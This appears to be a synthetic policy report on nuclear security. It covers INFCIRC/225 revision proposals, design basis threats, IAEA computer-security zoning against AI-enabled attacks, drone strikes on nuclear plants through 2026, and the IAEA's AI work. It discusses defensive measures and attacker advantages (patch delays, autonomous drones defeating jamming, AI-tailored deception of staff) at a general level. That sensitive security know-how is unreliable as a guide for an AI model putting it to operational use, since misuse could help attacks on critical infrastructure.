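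### How a new threat reaches an operator

A design basis threat describes the numbers, knowledge, equipment and tactics of the insiders and outsiders a site must be able to defeat, and whether they work together. INFCIRC/225 recommends one for the most sensitive material and for facilities where sabotage could release a lot of radiation. Intelligence services, police and the regulator first assess who might attack nuclear sites and with what. The government then decides which of these capabilities operators must handle alone and which the police or armed forces will handle. The regulator gives the result to the operators, who design their defenses to match it and use analysis and exercises to show that the defenses work.

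Suppose a country has one power plant, and its design basis threat consists of a small armed group with help from one employee. Police learn that fraudsters in a neighboring country use AI to imitate company managers by phone. The government judges that saboteurs could do the same, so the regulator adds to the design basis threat that outsiders may be able to imitate a manager's voice. It gives the operator six months to respond. The operator reviews every procedure in which staff act on a spoken instruction and finds that a supervisor can approve a late visitor by phone. The operator now requires confirmation through a second channel. The regulator then arranges a test call with an imitated voice to see whether the guards follow the new rule.

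In this example, nobody had to amend the convention or wait for a new edition of INFCIRC/225. But the process works only if the government notices the new capability, judges it correctly and tells the operator. States usually keep their design basis threats secret, for good reason, so their neighbors cannot check whether they have taken these steps. NTI considers the 2011 definition of the process sound, but criticizes the text for not stressing that states should monitor threats continuously and make sure operators respond.

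### How specific should the new text be?

Case Lackner would add very little about particular technologies, because nobody can predict which ones will matter most in five or ten years and the new text has to remain usable for at least ten. It should name specific threats only where unavoidable and leave details to lower-level publications that the IAEA can replace sooner. Under Case Lackner's short proposed edits, states would regularly update their protection to reflect changes in the threat, "including those due to new and emerging technologies". A paragraph that now concentrates on airborne and stand-off attacks (those carried out from a distance) would also cover attacks with new technologies, "digital and otherwise".

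NTI adopts much of this wording but also wants states to analyze threats continuously, pass information to operators promptly and monitor how operators respond. Design basis threats would include capabilities that adversaries have already shown in the country or nearby. NTI also wants the Implementing Guides to set a minimum threat for all nuclear power plants and Category I material. This minimum would include a well-placed insider, a modest group of well-armed outsiders able to work as more than one team, and cooperation between the insider and the outsiders. States would also have to consider cyberattacks, drones, and plausible capabilities that nobody has yet demonstrated.

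Both papers draw lessons about resilience from the COVID-19 pandemic, when many nuclear sites and regulators had to operate under restrictions for long periods. Case Lackner proposes amending one paragraph to say that a state's protection should also hold up in unplanned situations and have the resources to do so. NTI wants states and operators to plan in more detail for long crises, including staff shortages, loss of off-site power, broken supply chains and the need for remote inspections. It would also make continuous improvement a basic principle, so that states regularly collect information on threats, test their defenses and fix what fails.

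The case for general wording is partly political. All member states have to accept the changes, and Case Lackner expects that more ambitious changes will take longer to adopt, possibly until the next revision is already in progress. Simply reopening the text for the sixth revision could also leave the recommendations weaker than they are now. Holgate reports that governments which have long resisted the IAEA's role in nuclear security have become more aggressive, and that they blocked consensus on the conclusions of the agency's 2024 security conference. Still, resistance can fade. Important governments once argued that cybersecurity had no place in nuclear security, but they have since accepted that it does.

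National discretion also has a practical justification. Facilities and threats differ from country to country, and a government knows more about violent groups on its territory than an international committee in Vienna does. Sitara Noor, writing for the Lowy Institute (2026), accepts that nuclear security as a whole is hard to standardize for this reason, but thinks states could make more uniform progress on physical protection, a narrower task whose measures experts can assess technically.

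These arguments count against naming drones or AI models in INFCIRC/225, but they are much weaker against NTI's clause on continuous monitoring. That clause mentions no particular technology, so it would not go out of date, and it leaves each state free to define its own threats. The proposed minimum threat is harder to reconcile with national discretion. NTI rightly puts it in the lower-level guides, where regulators could use it as a benchmark without having to defend it as a new international standard.

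### Can a slow cycle track fast technology?

If Revision 6 appears in 2028, INFCIRC/225 will have gone 17 years without an update. A text revised that rarely cannot keep up with drones or AI in any detail. The lower tiers of guidance change only somewhat faster. The IAEA replaced its 2009 guide to the design basis threat in 2021. Its guide to information security came out in 2015. The draft revision of that guide, which refers to Principle L (IAEA 2025), had reached Step 12, the last step shown on GRS's tracking page, *Security of Sensitive Information for Nuclear Security*. The committee also agreed in June 2025 to update a technical guide on computer security to take account of AI and cloud computing. At the lower tiers, the IAEA can also add a guide on a new subject without reopening an old one.

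The delay matters more for countries building their first reactors, whose regulators depend most on the published text. A country with strong intelligence services and an experienced regulator can update its design basis threat whenever it needs to. Advisory missions could help the newer countries, but NTI found that only a third of countries with nuclear material or facilities had asked for one on physical protection in the previous five years. The IAEA carried out three in 2024, compared with five or six a year before the pandemic, and Holgate reports that the fund that pays for most of its security work is shrinking. NTI also proposes that governments exchange non-sensitive information about threats, which may help these countries more than any new paragraph in INFCIRC/225 and could start before the revision is finished.

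## Can IAEA computer security guidance cope with AI-enabled attacks?

The IAEA's computer security guidance should work fairly well against the worst attacks, those that could release radiation or help someone steal nuclear material. Operators who follow it protect the systems involved as though an attack were certain. The guidance is weaker where operators have to estimate what attackers can do and how fast, because AI is making those estimates outdated. The agency published its two main guides in 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT appeared.

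### What computers do at a nuclear facility

The IAEA's *Computer Security for Nuclear Security*, a guide for governments and operators, names four jobs that computers do at nuclear facilities: safety, process control, security and material accounting. Facilities also have ordinary business computers. A compromise means something different in each case:

- Safety systems keep the nuclear reaction under control, remove heat and contain radioactive material. If one fails when the plant needs it, radiation could reach people outside the site.
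- Control systems run the plant from day to day. An attack on them could stop power production or damage equipment, but separate safety systems should still prevent an accident.
- Physical protection systems include alarms, access gates and the guards' communications. Disabling them releases no radiation, but it could let an intruder in.
- Accounting systems record how much nuclear material the facility has and where it is. False records could hide a theft.
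- Business systems handle email, purchasing and personnel files. They matter least to safety, but they can contain useful documents and give an attacker a route toward other systems.

Some information has to stay secret, while other information mainly has to be correct and arrive on time. A site's security plan is sensitive for as long as it is in force. A boiler pressure reading is sensitive only at the moment a controller acts on it, but a false reading then could do harm.

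The IAEA also ranks the ways a compromised system can malfunction. In the worst case, the system could do anything without anyone noticing. The IAEA ranks outright failure as less serious, along with strange behavior that operators can see.

### From functions to zones

The IAEA's *Computer Security Techniques for Nuclear Facilities* (2021) sets out the method for a single facility. Its companion volume, *Computer Security of Instrumentation and Control Systems at Nuclear Facilities* (2018), covers the sensors, controllers and displays used to run a plant, from their design to their removal.

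The operator first lists every function the facility has to perform, whether or not a computer performs it. The operator then ranks these functions by the worst result of a compromise, including the effect on other functions that depend on them. For example, a radiation detector that protects staff may also reveal someone carrying nuclear material out of the building. The detector needs the stronger protection that the second purpose requires, unless the operator installs a separate device for each purpose.

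Next, the operator gives each function a security level. The IAEA's example for a power plant has five:

| Level | What a compromise could do | Typical system | Connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Expose people outside the site to radiation | Automatic reactor protection | Data can leave but not enter; no remote maintenance |
| 2 | Weaken plant safety, the main nuclear process, physical protection or emergency management | Operational control | Data can leave; only necessary acknowledgements and controlled signals can enter; no remote maintenance |
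| 3 | Cause other major effects, such as lost power generation | Process supervision in the control room | Limited traffic with level 4; no internet; remote maintenance case by case |
| 4 | Affect plant performance in the longer term | Work permits and maintenance documents | No internet; controlled remote maintenance |
| 5 | Have no effect on safety or plant performance | Office software | Internet access with protective measures |

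The operator then groups systems with the same level and similar needs into zones, so that one set of rules covers each zone. Locks and firewalls protect the boundaries. At the strictest boundaries, the operator installs a data diode, a device that lets data through in only one direction. For systems that only store secrets, the operator reverses the direction, so files can enter a restricted network but not leave it.

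Finally, the operator tests the arrangement. The people who set the requirements, those who carry them out and those who check them should be independent of one another. Simulated attacks on live equipment could cause trouble, so the IAEA wants any test system to resemble the real one closely and to be restorable afterward.

Suppose the engineers at a power plant want to see reactor data on their office computers. The operator assigns automatic reactor shutdown to security level 1, the control room display of the reactor's condition to level 2, performance analysis to level 3 and email to level 5. Data diodes carry readings outward from the shutdown system to the display and from the display to the analysis computer. A daily report for the engineers passes through a further controlled boundary to reach the office.

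An engineer then asks to adjust a shutdown setting from the office. The operator refuses because that would require a path into level 1. Someone must make the change on site, under a two-person procedure. The operator also has a separate team test a copy of the system to confirm that nothing can travel inward. If an infected email reaches the office, the plant may lose a day's reports, but the shutdown system keeps working because it doesn't depend on the other three systems.

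### What past attacks reached

According to public accounts of three well-known incidents, attackers reached industrial controllers in one and business data in the other two. None of the accounts describes an attacker disabling a reactor's safety systems or causing a radiation release.

Stuxnet, malicious software discovered in 2010, reached the controllers of gas centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant. The Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, estimated that it may have destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges. Iranian officials said it also infected the personal computers of staff at the Bushehr power plant, but not the plant's main systems. Most analysts attribute Stuxnet to the United States and Israel, neither of which has confirmed it.

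In December 2014, hackers published plant documents and employees' personal data from Korea Hydro and Nuclear Power, which operates South Korea's reactors. They threatened further harm unless the company shut down three reactors. The company said that the reactors' control systems were on a separate network and that the hackers had not reached them. The reactors kept running. South Korean investigators blamed North Korea, which denied responsibility.

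In 2019, malware infected a computer on an internet-connected administrative network at India's Kudankulam nuclear power plant. A plant official first denied that there had been an attack. A day later, the operator, the Nuclear Power Corporation of India, confirmed the infection and said the plant's critical internal network was separate and unaffected. There is no public evidence that the malware reached the reactor controls, although NTI describes the incident as an attack on "mission-critical" systems.

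The damage in the Korean and Indian cases stayed on the business side, which fits the zone model, although the main evidence in both cases is the operator's own statement. Stuxnet shows that separation from the internet is not enough against an attacker with a state's resources and detailed knowledge of the plant. The IAEA accepts this limit. Even a zone without a permanent network connection needs occasional updates, and each update gives an attacker an opportunity.

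### Which assumptions does AI change?

AI makes attacks more likely, but it does not change how much harm a failed safety system would do. Security levels depend on consequences, so most of them should stay as they are. For scenarios that could end in theft of nuclear material or an unacceptable release of radiation, the IAEA also tells operators to treat the attack as certain by setting its likelihood at 1. An operator who has done this does not need to revise that likelihood when AI makes attackers more capable.

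But the operator must first decide which scenarios are credible, using the government's design basis threat and its own analysis of likely attackers. If it dismissed a scenario years ago because only a few governments had the skill, the rule about likelihood never applied to that scenario. AI could leave a gap at the highest levels too, until someone reviews which scenarios are credible.

An annex to *Computer Security for Nuclear Security* contains sample profiles that sort attackers by skills, resources, time and motive. According to the IAEA, terrorists' past cyberattacks were mostly unsophisticated, such as defacing websites, though their skills may be growing. A disgruntled employee without technical training can use ready-made tools but generally cannot spend long hours on an attack. An AI model that writes code and works unattended could supply both the skill and the time. Insiders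 may gain the most, because they already have access to the plant and knowledge of how it works, which a model cannot easily provide.

Unskilled attackers could get expert help before today's AI models existed. The IAEA warned in 2021 that criminals were selling hacking as a service to people who lacked the skills, and that attackers could pay or force experts to help them. A government that took this warning seriously would already have stopped assuming that unskilled groups could carry out only simple attacks.

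The best evidence on AI's ability to find and exploit software flaws comes from 2026. In April, the AI company Anthropic restricted access to its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, citing a leap in hacking ability. Through a program called Project Glasswing, it gave the model to selected organizations so that they could secure their software. In June, the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence on the model and found a real jump in its ability to exploit flaws, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. On 9 June, Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

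For a nuclear plant, faster exploitation of known flaws may be the more serious of the two problems. An office can usually install a supplier's patch within days, but a plant often cannot, because any change to a safety system has to go through long and costly procedures. The IAEA acknowledges that this delay leaves the system at risk for some time, and asks operators to provide other protection while they assess the patch. Old equipment may be impossible to change. If AI shortens the time between the announcement of a flaw and its first use in an attack, the plant will depend on this temporary protection sooner and more often.

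Faster discovery of software flaws would also create more work for operators. The IAEA wants them to review their risk assessment whenever a new flaw invalidates a protective measure or an assumption behind it. A few reviews a year are manageable, but weekly reviews would be much harder, especially for the small teams in countries with one or two reactors. Removing software that a system does not need, which the IAEA calls hardening, helps because operators can ignore patches for functions they have removed.

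Faster discovery of flaws would also weaken layered defense. The IAEA asks for layers that differ from one another, so that a single flaw cannot open several at once. This works well as long as usable flaws are rare. If an attacker can find flaws in two unrelated products in the same month, using different products protects less than it used to. Combining different kinds of measures should stay effective longer, because a flaw in a firewall does not open a locked cabinet or remove the second person from a two-person procedure.

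AI has also weakened the guidance's assumptions about deception. The IAEA already describes the "unwitting insider", an employee whom an attacker tricks into helping, and it recommends training and test messages. For *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies*, Shaw, Williams and colleagues (2025) interviewed 32 experts, mainly about nuclear forces. They warn that AI can sort large numbers of people into groups and send each group tailored false messages. These can arrive through personal email or social media, where an employer does not see them. Civil plants have the same weakness. Training people to spot clumsy messages will not help much against convincing ones, so procedures that do not rely on an employee's judgment, such as confirming an instruction through a second channel, now matter more.

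### Why physical harm is still difficult

Three features of nuclear plants still limit what an attacker can do with better software skills. One is the data diode, which lets data flow in only one direction. If the diode enforces that direction in hardware, an attacker has no return path to exploit, however capable their AI model is. An ordinary firewall relies on software rules, in which a clever attacker may find a mistake. Even with a diode, the operator still has to control the other ways in, such as maintenance equipment and updates.

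Analogue equipment also provides some protection. The IAEA allows a lower security level for a digital system if staff can get the same information from an analogue instrument or by checking in person, because a failure of the digital system then matters less. This protection is incomplete because technicians may calibrate analogue instruments with digital tools. Plants will also lose some of it as they replace old equipment with digital systems, unless they keep the older instruments as a backup.

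The third is conservative design. The IAEA recommends that systems at the highest levels be simple and predictable, and stay secure if a protective measure fails. A function as important as shutdown may have two independent systems of different types. To cause a release, an attacker would have to defeat several such systems, probably at the same time, and understand that plant's physics as well as its software.

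Defenders can also use AI. Suppliers can use it to search their own products for flaws before delivery, and Project Glasswing gave some organizations an early start. Software that looks for unusual behavior should do well in the strictest zones, where normal behavior hardly varies. But repairing a plant takes much longer than finding the fault, so defenders are still slower than attackers when both have the same access to AI. Restricting access to a model helps defenders only until other developers build comparable ones, and a plant may need longer than that to install its patches.

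On balance, AI has so far raised the risk of stolen documents, interrupted production and false information more than the risk of a radiation release. That judgment assumes the operator has built the zones, which the IAEA can only recommend. An old plant with undocumented connections between its networks lacks the protection described here.

### AI installed inside the plant

A plant's own AI systems also need protection. Under IAEA guidance, a computer system that nobody has assessed is "unassigned", and the operator should usually apply very strict measures to it or keep it out. This would include a new AI tool. If the tool runs on a cloud service, the operator remains responsible for it and needs a contract that covers access, the separation of its data from other customers' data, and deletion.

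AI is poorly suited to the highest security levels. The IAEA wants level 1 systems to be verifiable and testable against attack, and wants the links out of them to be completely predictable. Nobody can test a large language model against every input it might receive. Shaw and colleagues list further problems with AI tools in general: they produce plausible falsehoods, they may not do what their users want, attackers can manipulate them, and staff who rely on them can lose skills. The loss of skills is a serious concern for a plant that needs its operators to take over in an emergency.

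A general-purpose assistant creates a different problem. It is useful because it can search maintenance records, procedures, purchasing files and perhaps security documents together. But the zone model assigns each system the security level of its most important function, and the IAEA warns against letting one user collect access rights across the site. An assistant that reads everything would need the strictest protection required for any of its sources, which would rule out the internet connection that many commercial products need. Several small assistants, each confined to one zone, would be less convenient but much easier to secure.

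A tool that only receives data is easier to place. Software that predicts when a pump will fail can sit outside a data diode, where it can read the pump's measurements but can't send it commands. It can still do harm if it wrongly reports that the pump is fine and staff postpone maintenance. The operator should set the tool's security level by what people do with its advice, and protect the training data and the model as well as the computer that runs it. The IAEA's method can handle this because it already counts failure to schedule maintenance among the effects of a compromised function.

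### Updating the guides

The guides' method is sound, but they need updating in places. According to a 2021 IAEA guide, the agency's 2015 guide, *Security of Nuclear Information*, deals mainly with paper and other hard copies. This focus is poorly suited to a time when AI can quickly process large amounts of open information, as NTI points out. Documents that are harmless individually may be sensitive together, and an operator who classifies them one by one could miss this. A revision of the 2015 guide is almost finished.

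The 2018 volume on instrumentation and control is also due for revision. The IAEA (2025) says in its plan for the revision that the text has gaps and is not aligned with the newer computer security guides.

INFCIRC/225, which the IAEA is revising separately, deals with protecting computers in two paragraphs. They cover systems for physical protection, safety and material accounting. NTI considers this scope too narrow because nuclear operators now use digital systems throughout their operations. The Korean breach supports NTI's view, since the theft of files caused harm without any of those systems failing. The IAEA's 2021 guides already extend protection to office computers, so the narrow wording has little effect on a country that follows them. Broader wording would matter most in countries whose regulators copy INFCIRC/225 into law and leave the more detailed guides optional.

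## Can nuclear facilities be protected against drones?

A nuclear plant can usually survive a hit from a small drone, but its guards cannot reliably stop one from reaching it. Drones that struck reactor buildings at the Zaporizhzhia plant in Ukraine in April 2024 left little more than scorch marks. In May 2026, a drone set fire to a generator outside the inner perimeter of the Barakah plant in the United Arab Emirates, and one reactor relied on emergency diesel generators for about a day. The worst attacks have come during wars, when a plant's own guards can do very little.

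### Why the air is a gap

Physical protection on the ground works by delaying intruders. Sensors detect them, barriers slow them down, and armed guards arrive before they reach vital equipment. A drone crosses all of these layers in seconds, so the guards have little time to respond. Its pilot may be kilometers away, too far for the guards to make an arrest.

A drone over a nuclear site may be only a nuisance, flown by a hobbyist or a protester, but it can also film the site, draw guards away, or carry explosives. NTI warns of the last three uses and lists France, Ukraine and the Middle East as places where drones were used in attempted attacks. The best-known French cases were overflights and a protest, which call for a different response from an armed attack. But guards often cannot tell the purpose of a drone in flight.

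### Overflights in peacetime

In autumn 2014, drones flew over more than a dozen French nuclear sites. They damaged nothing, and the authorities never publicly established who had flown most of them. In July 2018, Greenpeace activists crashed a drone shaped like Superman into a building at the Bugey plant near Lyon to argue that the site was poorly protected. The operator, EDF, said the crash had not affected safety.

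In September 2019, several drones flew over the Palo Verde plant in Arizona on two consecutive nights. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) recorded no damage, and investigators did not identify the pilots.

On 9 November 2025, the energy company Engie reported three drones over its Doel plant in Belgium, which is in a no-fly zone. Engie later raised the number to five and said they had stayed for about an hour, according to van Evert (2025), in *Drones are an increasing security problem for nuclear power plants*. The flights did not affect the plant's operation, but until the pilots are identified, nobody can rule out that some of these flights were reconnaissance.

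### Hits in wartime

Since 2024, drones have repeatedly damaged nuclear sites or the equipment around them:

- On 7 April 2024, drones hit reactor containment structures at Zaporizhzhia at least three times and caused one casualty. IAEA experts found superficial scorching on one dome but no structural damage to anything important for nuclear safety, according to JURIST's *International Atomic Energy Agency chief condemns drone strike on Zaporizhzhia* (2024). Russia and Ukraine accused each other.
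- In June 2024, drones struck electrical substations near the same plant. The plant's power lines kept working, but the damage affected radiation monitoring equipment outside it, as the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Warns About Drones Near Zaporizhzhia* records.
- On 14 February 2025, a drone with an explosive warhead pierced the steel arch over the reactor destroyed at Chernobyl in 1986. Radiation levels stayed normal, but firefighters needed weeks to put out smoldering material inside the roof. The IAEA later found that the arch could no longer confine radioactive material as designed, though its load-bearing structure had no permanent damage. Ukraine blamed Russia, which denied responsibility.
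- On 17 May 2026, three drones entered the United Arab Emirates. Air defenses intercepted two, and the third hit the generator at Barakah.
- On 30 May 2026, a drone made a hole in the wall of a turbine hall at Zaporizhzhia and damaged the cladding of an empty pipe. Euromaidan Press' *IAEA documents military activity near all Ukraine’s nuclear sites* (2026) adds that IAEA teams had recorded more than 100 drones near Ukrainian nuclear sites in two weeks.
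- On 7 June 2026, a drone badly damaged the reception building of Ukraine's central spent fuel store, a few hundred meters from casks of used fuel. World Nuclear News' *IAEA warning after drone hits used fuel facility near Chernobyl* (2026) notes that the damage included the office of the IAEA's own safeguards inspectors.
- In September 2026, a drone struck the cooling tower of an operating reactor at Russia's Kursk plant. It caused no fire and did not change the reactor's status, according to the Free Press Journal's *IAEA Condemns Drone Strike On Russia’s Kursk Nuclear Plant Cooling Tower* (2026).

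### What the concrete does not protect

A containment building is a thick shell of reinforced concrete around the reactor. It is designed mainly to hold in steam and radioactive material after a reactor accident, and to withstand earthquakes and storms. Some designs also allow for an aircraft crash. Since 2009, the NRC has required designers of new reactors to assess the effects of a large airliner crash.

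Belga News Agency's *Drones sighted over Doel nuclear plant* quotes the energy expert Luc Pauwels, who said after the flights that reactors can withstand aircraft up to the size of large passenger jets, so drones pose no structural threat. The inspection at Zaporizhzhia supports his claim for small drones and containment buildings. It does not show what a heavy military weapon would do, and the rest of a plant is less robust than the containment building.

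The most immediate concern is the plant's power supply. Nuclear fuel keeps giving off heat after a reactor shuts down, and the pumps that cool it need electricity. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, told the UN Security Council that a hit on a plant's power lines could make a core meltdown more likely. In the worst cases, people up to several hundred kilometers away might have to evacuate or take shelter, according to World Nuclear News' *Grossi warns at Security Council against attacks on nuclear plants*.

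When a drone strike cut outside power to a reactor at the UAE's Barakah plant, backup power worked. The Arms Control Association's *Drone Strike on UAE Nuclear Plant Raises Concerns* (2026) calls this the first known case of a military attack cutting outside power to an operating commercial reactor. That seems to be wrong, since strikes on Ukraine's grid did the same to operating reactors in November 2022. The six reactors at Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia plant, all now shut down, had lost outside power 18 times by early June 2026, most recently for 15 hours.

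Used fuel stays dangerously radioactive long after it leaves the reactor, so operators have to keep it cooled or shielded. Drones have exploded near used fuel more than once. Teknisk Ukeblad's *IAEA*, a Norwegian news item, reports that one exploded in the dry storage area for used fuel at Zaporizhzhia in the summer of 2026. Radiation levels remained stable.

Attacks on staff have killed more people than attacks on buildings, and a plant can replace a burned-out generator much faster than it can replace an experienced operator. On 30 June 2026, drones wrecked much of the fire station that backs up Zaporizhzhia's own fire brigade (Xinhua, *Drone attacks damage fire station backing Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, says IAEA chief*, 2026). Two weeks later, Russia told the IAEA that a drone had killed the plant's chief engineer. On 18 August, an explosion at a bus stop that workers used caused 16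 casualties, one of them fatal (Xinhua, *IAEA condemns attack targeting Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant staff*, 2026). On 9 November, a drone killed an electrician on his way to work, which brought the deaths in the IAEA's record since 29 October to three, one of them alleged only by Russian officials (Katola, *Drone kills Russian-occupied Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant electrician on his way to work*, 2026).

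### Who may stop a drone?

The United States and the United Kingdom both expect operators to notice and report drones, and leave bringing them down mainly to the authorities.

| | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Must the operator be able to defeat a drone? | No; the NRC decided in 2019 not to require it | It depends on the government's secret design basis threat, which the site's security plan must address |
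| Who may disable one? | Authorized federal agencies and, under a law of December 2025, trained state and local police | Police with the proper authorization |
| What must the operator report? | Suspicious flights, within four hours, to the NRC, the FBI, local police and air traffic control | Security incidents, within 24 hours, to the Office for Nuclear Regulation |

The NRC based its decision on a study that found drones could not exploit any weakness serious enough to cause a radiation release or a theft of weapons-grade material. American rules already assume that attackers may have help from an insider, so they would learn little new from aerial images. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, called the decision irresponsible because drones could also assist a ground attack. His objection has become stronger since 2019, as armed drones have become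 cheaper and far more common.

There are good reasons to keep private guards from shooting at drones or jamming them. American law treats a drone as an aircraft, so destroying one without authority can be a serious crime. Jamming can disrupt other radio users, including aircraft, and a bullet or a falling drone can hurt someone. But a drone may be gone before the police arrive. Unmanned Airspace's *Drones spotted over Belgian nuclear plant* cites a newspaper report that Belgium's federal police were slow to deploy their interception team when drones appeared over Brussels Airport, five days before the Doel flights. The team has about 30 certified officers nationwide. Stationing trained police at each plant would solve the delay, but it would be expensive for something that may happen once in several years.

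### Autonomy and swarms

Much counter-drone equipment jams the radio link between drone and pilot, or the satellite signals that the drone uses to navigate. The drone then lands, drifts or flies home. A drone that navigates with a camera and onboard software needs neither signal, so jamming may have no effect, and the defender has to stop it physically or rely on the target being strong enough to withstand the attack.

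Air defenses that stop most drones can still let many through when a coordinated swarm attacks. At Barakah, they stopped two of three drones. At that rate, ten of 30 drones would get through, and a large group arriving at once would probably be harder to stop than three. NTI expects AI to enable automated swarms that overwhelm existing defenses.

Shaw and colleagues illustrate the trend with Ukraine's attack of 1 June 2025 on five Russian airbases, which used drones launched from civilian trucks parked nearby. The attack showed that drones launched close to a target can bypass a country's air defenses, even thousands of kilometers from the front. It is weaker evidence about autonomy, because Ukrainian officials said that human pilots had steered the drones remotely, with software as a backup. None of the published accounts of drones at nuclear sites describes an autonomous swarm.

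Autonomy therefore weakens the method police can use most safely in peacetime. The alternatives are interceptor drones, guns and missiles, which suit an army better than a plant's guards. Passive measures such as screens, spare transformers and well-separated backup generators work the same way whether or not a drone has a pilot.

### When the attacker is a state

Nuclear security rules mainly address threats from criminals and terrorists, and no plant operator can defeat an army. Russian troops seized the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant in March 2022, and in June 2025 the United States and Israel struck Iranian nuclear facilities at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan, mostly with bombs and missiles. The UK government's *Nuclear safety, security and safeguards in Ukraine* (2026) describes the risk to Ukraine's plants as far beyond anything their designers foresaw.

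Drones blur this division, because a militia can fly much the same models as an army. The reactor at Barakah needed its diesel generators after the drone attack. The Emirati authorities traced the drones to Iraqi territory, which suggests that militias supported by Iran launched them, but nobody has independently verified who was responsible. The United Nations' *Disaster Narrowly Averted in United Arab Emirates*, a press summary of the Security Council's debate, calls the drones Iranian. Nuclear security rules are meant for such an attack if a militia acted alone, but the law of war applies if Iran ordered it.

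Iran's power plant at Bushehr also came under fire in 2026, after the United States and Israel began a new campaign on 28 February. On 17 March, an unidentified projectile destroyed a structure 350 meters from the reactor. In early April, Iran reported a fourth incident, in which a fragment killed a member of the site's protection staff, according to UN News' *UN nuclear agency chief ‘deeply concerned’ by reports of latest attack* (2026). Reuters (2026) reported that the IAEA used satellite images to confirm impacts nearby, one of them 75 meters from the perimeter, and said the plant itself was undamaged.

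The attacks on Iran may have destroyed equipment, but they also weakened safeguards. In June 2026, Grossi told the IAEA Board that for almost a year inspectors had had no access to any of the declared facilities hit in June 2025. They could no longer account for the nuclear material there, including 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium.

### The IAEA's principles and the law of war

In March 2022, Grossi set out seven "pillars" for nuclear safety and security in armed conflict. They call for intact facilities, working safety and security systems, staff who can decide without undue pressure, outside power, supply routes, radiation monitoring with emergency plans, and contact with the regulator. Grossi then spent months seeking a demilitarized zone around Zaporizhzhia. World Nuclear News' *Grossi says Zaporizhzhia principles 'step in right direction'* explains that Russia and Ukraine could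 not agree on the details, so in May 2023 he gave the Security Council five principles for the plant instead:

- Nobody should attack the plant or launch attacks from it.
- Nobody should use it to store heavy weapons or as a base for troops who could attack from it.
- Nobody should put its outside power at risk.
- All equipment essential to its safe operation should be protected from attack and sabotage.
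- Nobody should take any action that undermines these principles.

In July 2024, the UN General Assembly called on all parties to the conflict to implement both sets, but neither side has signed a binding agreement to do so. The EEAS, the European Union's diplomatic service, has cited IAEA findings that some pillars were compromised at all five Ukrainian nuclear power plants. The IAEA has only a limited ability to check whether anyone is observing the five principles, and it has achieved more through small, specific deals. By September 2026, it had arranged seven local truces for repairs around Zaporizhzhia (Global Issues, *IAEA chief underscores commitment to nuclear safety and verification*, 2026).

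The main treaty rule is Article 56 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. It forbids attacks on nuclear power stations, even those that are military objectives, if the attack may release dangerous forces and cause severe civilian losses. A station loses this special protection if it gives regular, significant and direct support to military operations and attacking it is the only feasible way to stop that support. The article does not mention enrichment plants or separate fuel stores. Russia and Ukraine are parties to the protocol, but the United States, Israel and Iran are not. The general duties to spare civilians and avoid disproportionate harm still bind all of them.

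The amended physical protection convention does not fill the gap, because it excludes the activities of armed forces in an armed conflict.

### Proposals and objections

One proposal is a treaty that bans attacks on all peaceful nuclear facilities. India and Pakistan made a similar agreement on a smaller scale in 1988, when they promised not to attack each other's nuclear installations. They exchange lists of these installations every January. A global treaty would cover fuel plants and stores, and would apply regardless of how much radiation an attack might release. But governments that bomb an enrichment plant generally say that it serves a weapons program, so someone would need to decide before any attack whether a facility is peaceful. A ban could also tempt a government to place military work in protected facilities.

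The IAEA could also make strikes more politically damaging for attackers by naming them. Grossi has refused to do this in Ukraine, saying that the agency can report only what it has verified itself. Inspectors can examine a crater, but they often cannot establish who launched the drone. The IAEA also needs both sides' cooperation to keep its staff at the plant and arrange repairs. Making accusations that the accused would deny is not worth losing that access.

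Preparing plants better faces fewer political obstacles. World Nuclear News' *Military action near nuclear plants puts external power needs in spotlight* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Grossi saw no need for a big overhaul of safety standards but expected a closer look at how power lines reach nuclear plants. World Nuclear News' *IAEA says Barakah drone-strike response was effective* (2026) reports that an IAEA team that visited Barakah that autumn praised the plant's response and recommended more resilient infrastructure and closer coordination between safety and security staff. Such measures cost money and cannot stop a determined army, but they help against a militia's drone, a storm or an ordinary grid failure. An operator can therefore justify them without predicting who will attack next.

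## How has the IAEA organized its response to artificial intelligence?

The IAEA has spread its work on artificial intelligence across four departments: nuclear energy, safety and security, safeguards, and nuclear sciences. Each treats AI as an extension of its existing work. The departments have held meetings, started research projects, begun drafting guidance and given inspectors some software. Nearly all of this work concerns what AI can do for nuclear technology, or how to use AI safely at nuclear sites. No unit appears to be responsible for the risk that AI will help a government or a group get closer to a nuclear weapon.

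### From technical meetings to symposiums

The IAEA's safeguards department took up AI early. One of the four themes at its November 2018 symposium, a large event held every four years, included AI and image processing, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Holds Safeguards Symposium*. In October 2021, the IAEA held its first technical meeting on AI across all nuclear applications. Around the same time, it set up AI for Atoms, a platform for sharing knowledge on the subject. A 2022 publication surveyed possible uses of AI in fields from medicine and farming to fusion, nuclear power and safeguards. The IAEA has since started research projects on AI, including in human health.

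The main events of the next few years were these:

- In September 2024, the General Conference, the annual meeting of all member states, mentioned AI in a resolution, the IAEA's *Strengthening the Agency's activities related to nuclear science, technology and applications* (2024). Members noted AI's potential in nuclear science and stressed international cooperation. They also noted a new training publication on AI for medical physicists, and welcomed a contest for start-ups that use AI to protect food and water supplies from climate change. The paragraph contains nothing about misuse.
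- In January 2025, the safeguards department brought 30 outside experts to Vienna for a workshop on AI and published a summary. Australia, France, Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom helped pay for it.
- On 3 and 4 December 2025, the IAEA held its first symposium on AI and nuclear energy. Participants came from more than 250 organizations, according to Balkan Green Energy News' *IAEA hosts landmark symposium* (2025). The IAEA had announced that the results would feed into a framework for the responsible use of AI in the nuclear field.
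- In September 2026, the General Conference failed to agree on any of its five traditional resolutions, which set priorities for the IAEA's staff. The claim comes from Russia's mission in Vienna, as quoted in RIA Novosti's *Генконференция МАГАТЭ в этом году не приняла ни одной из пяти резолюций* (2026). Members did adopt a resolution on safeguards in the Middle East, according to Xinhua's *IAEA adopts Egypt-proposed resolution on monitoring nuclear facilities in Middle East* (2026).
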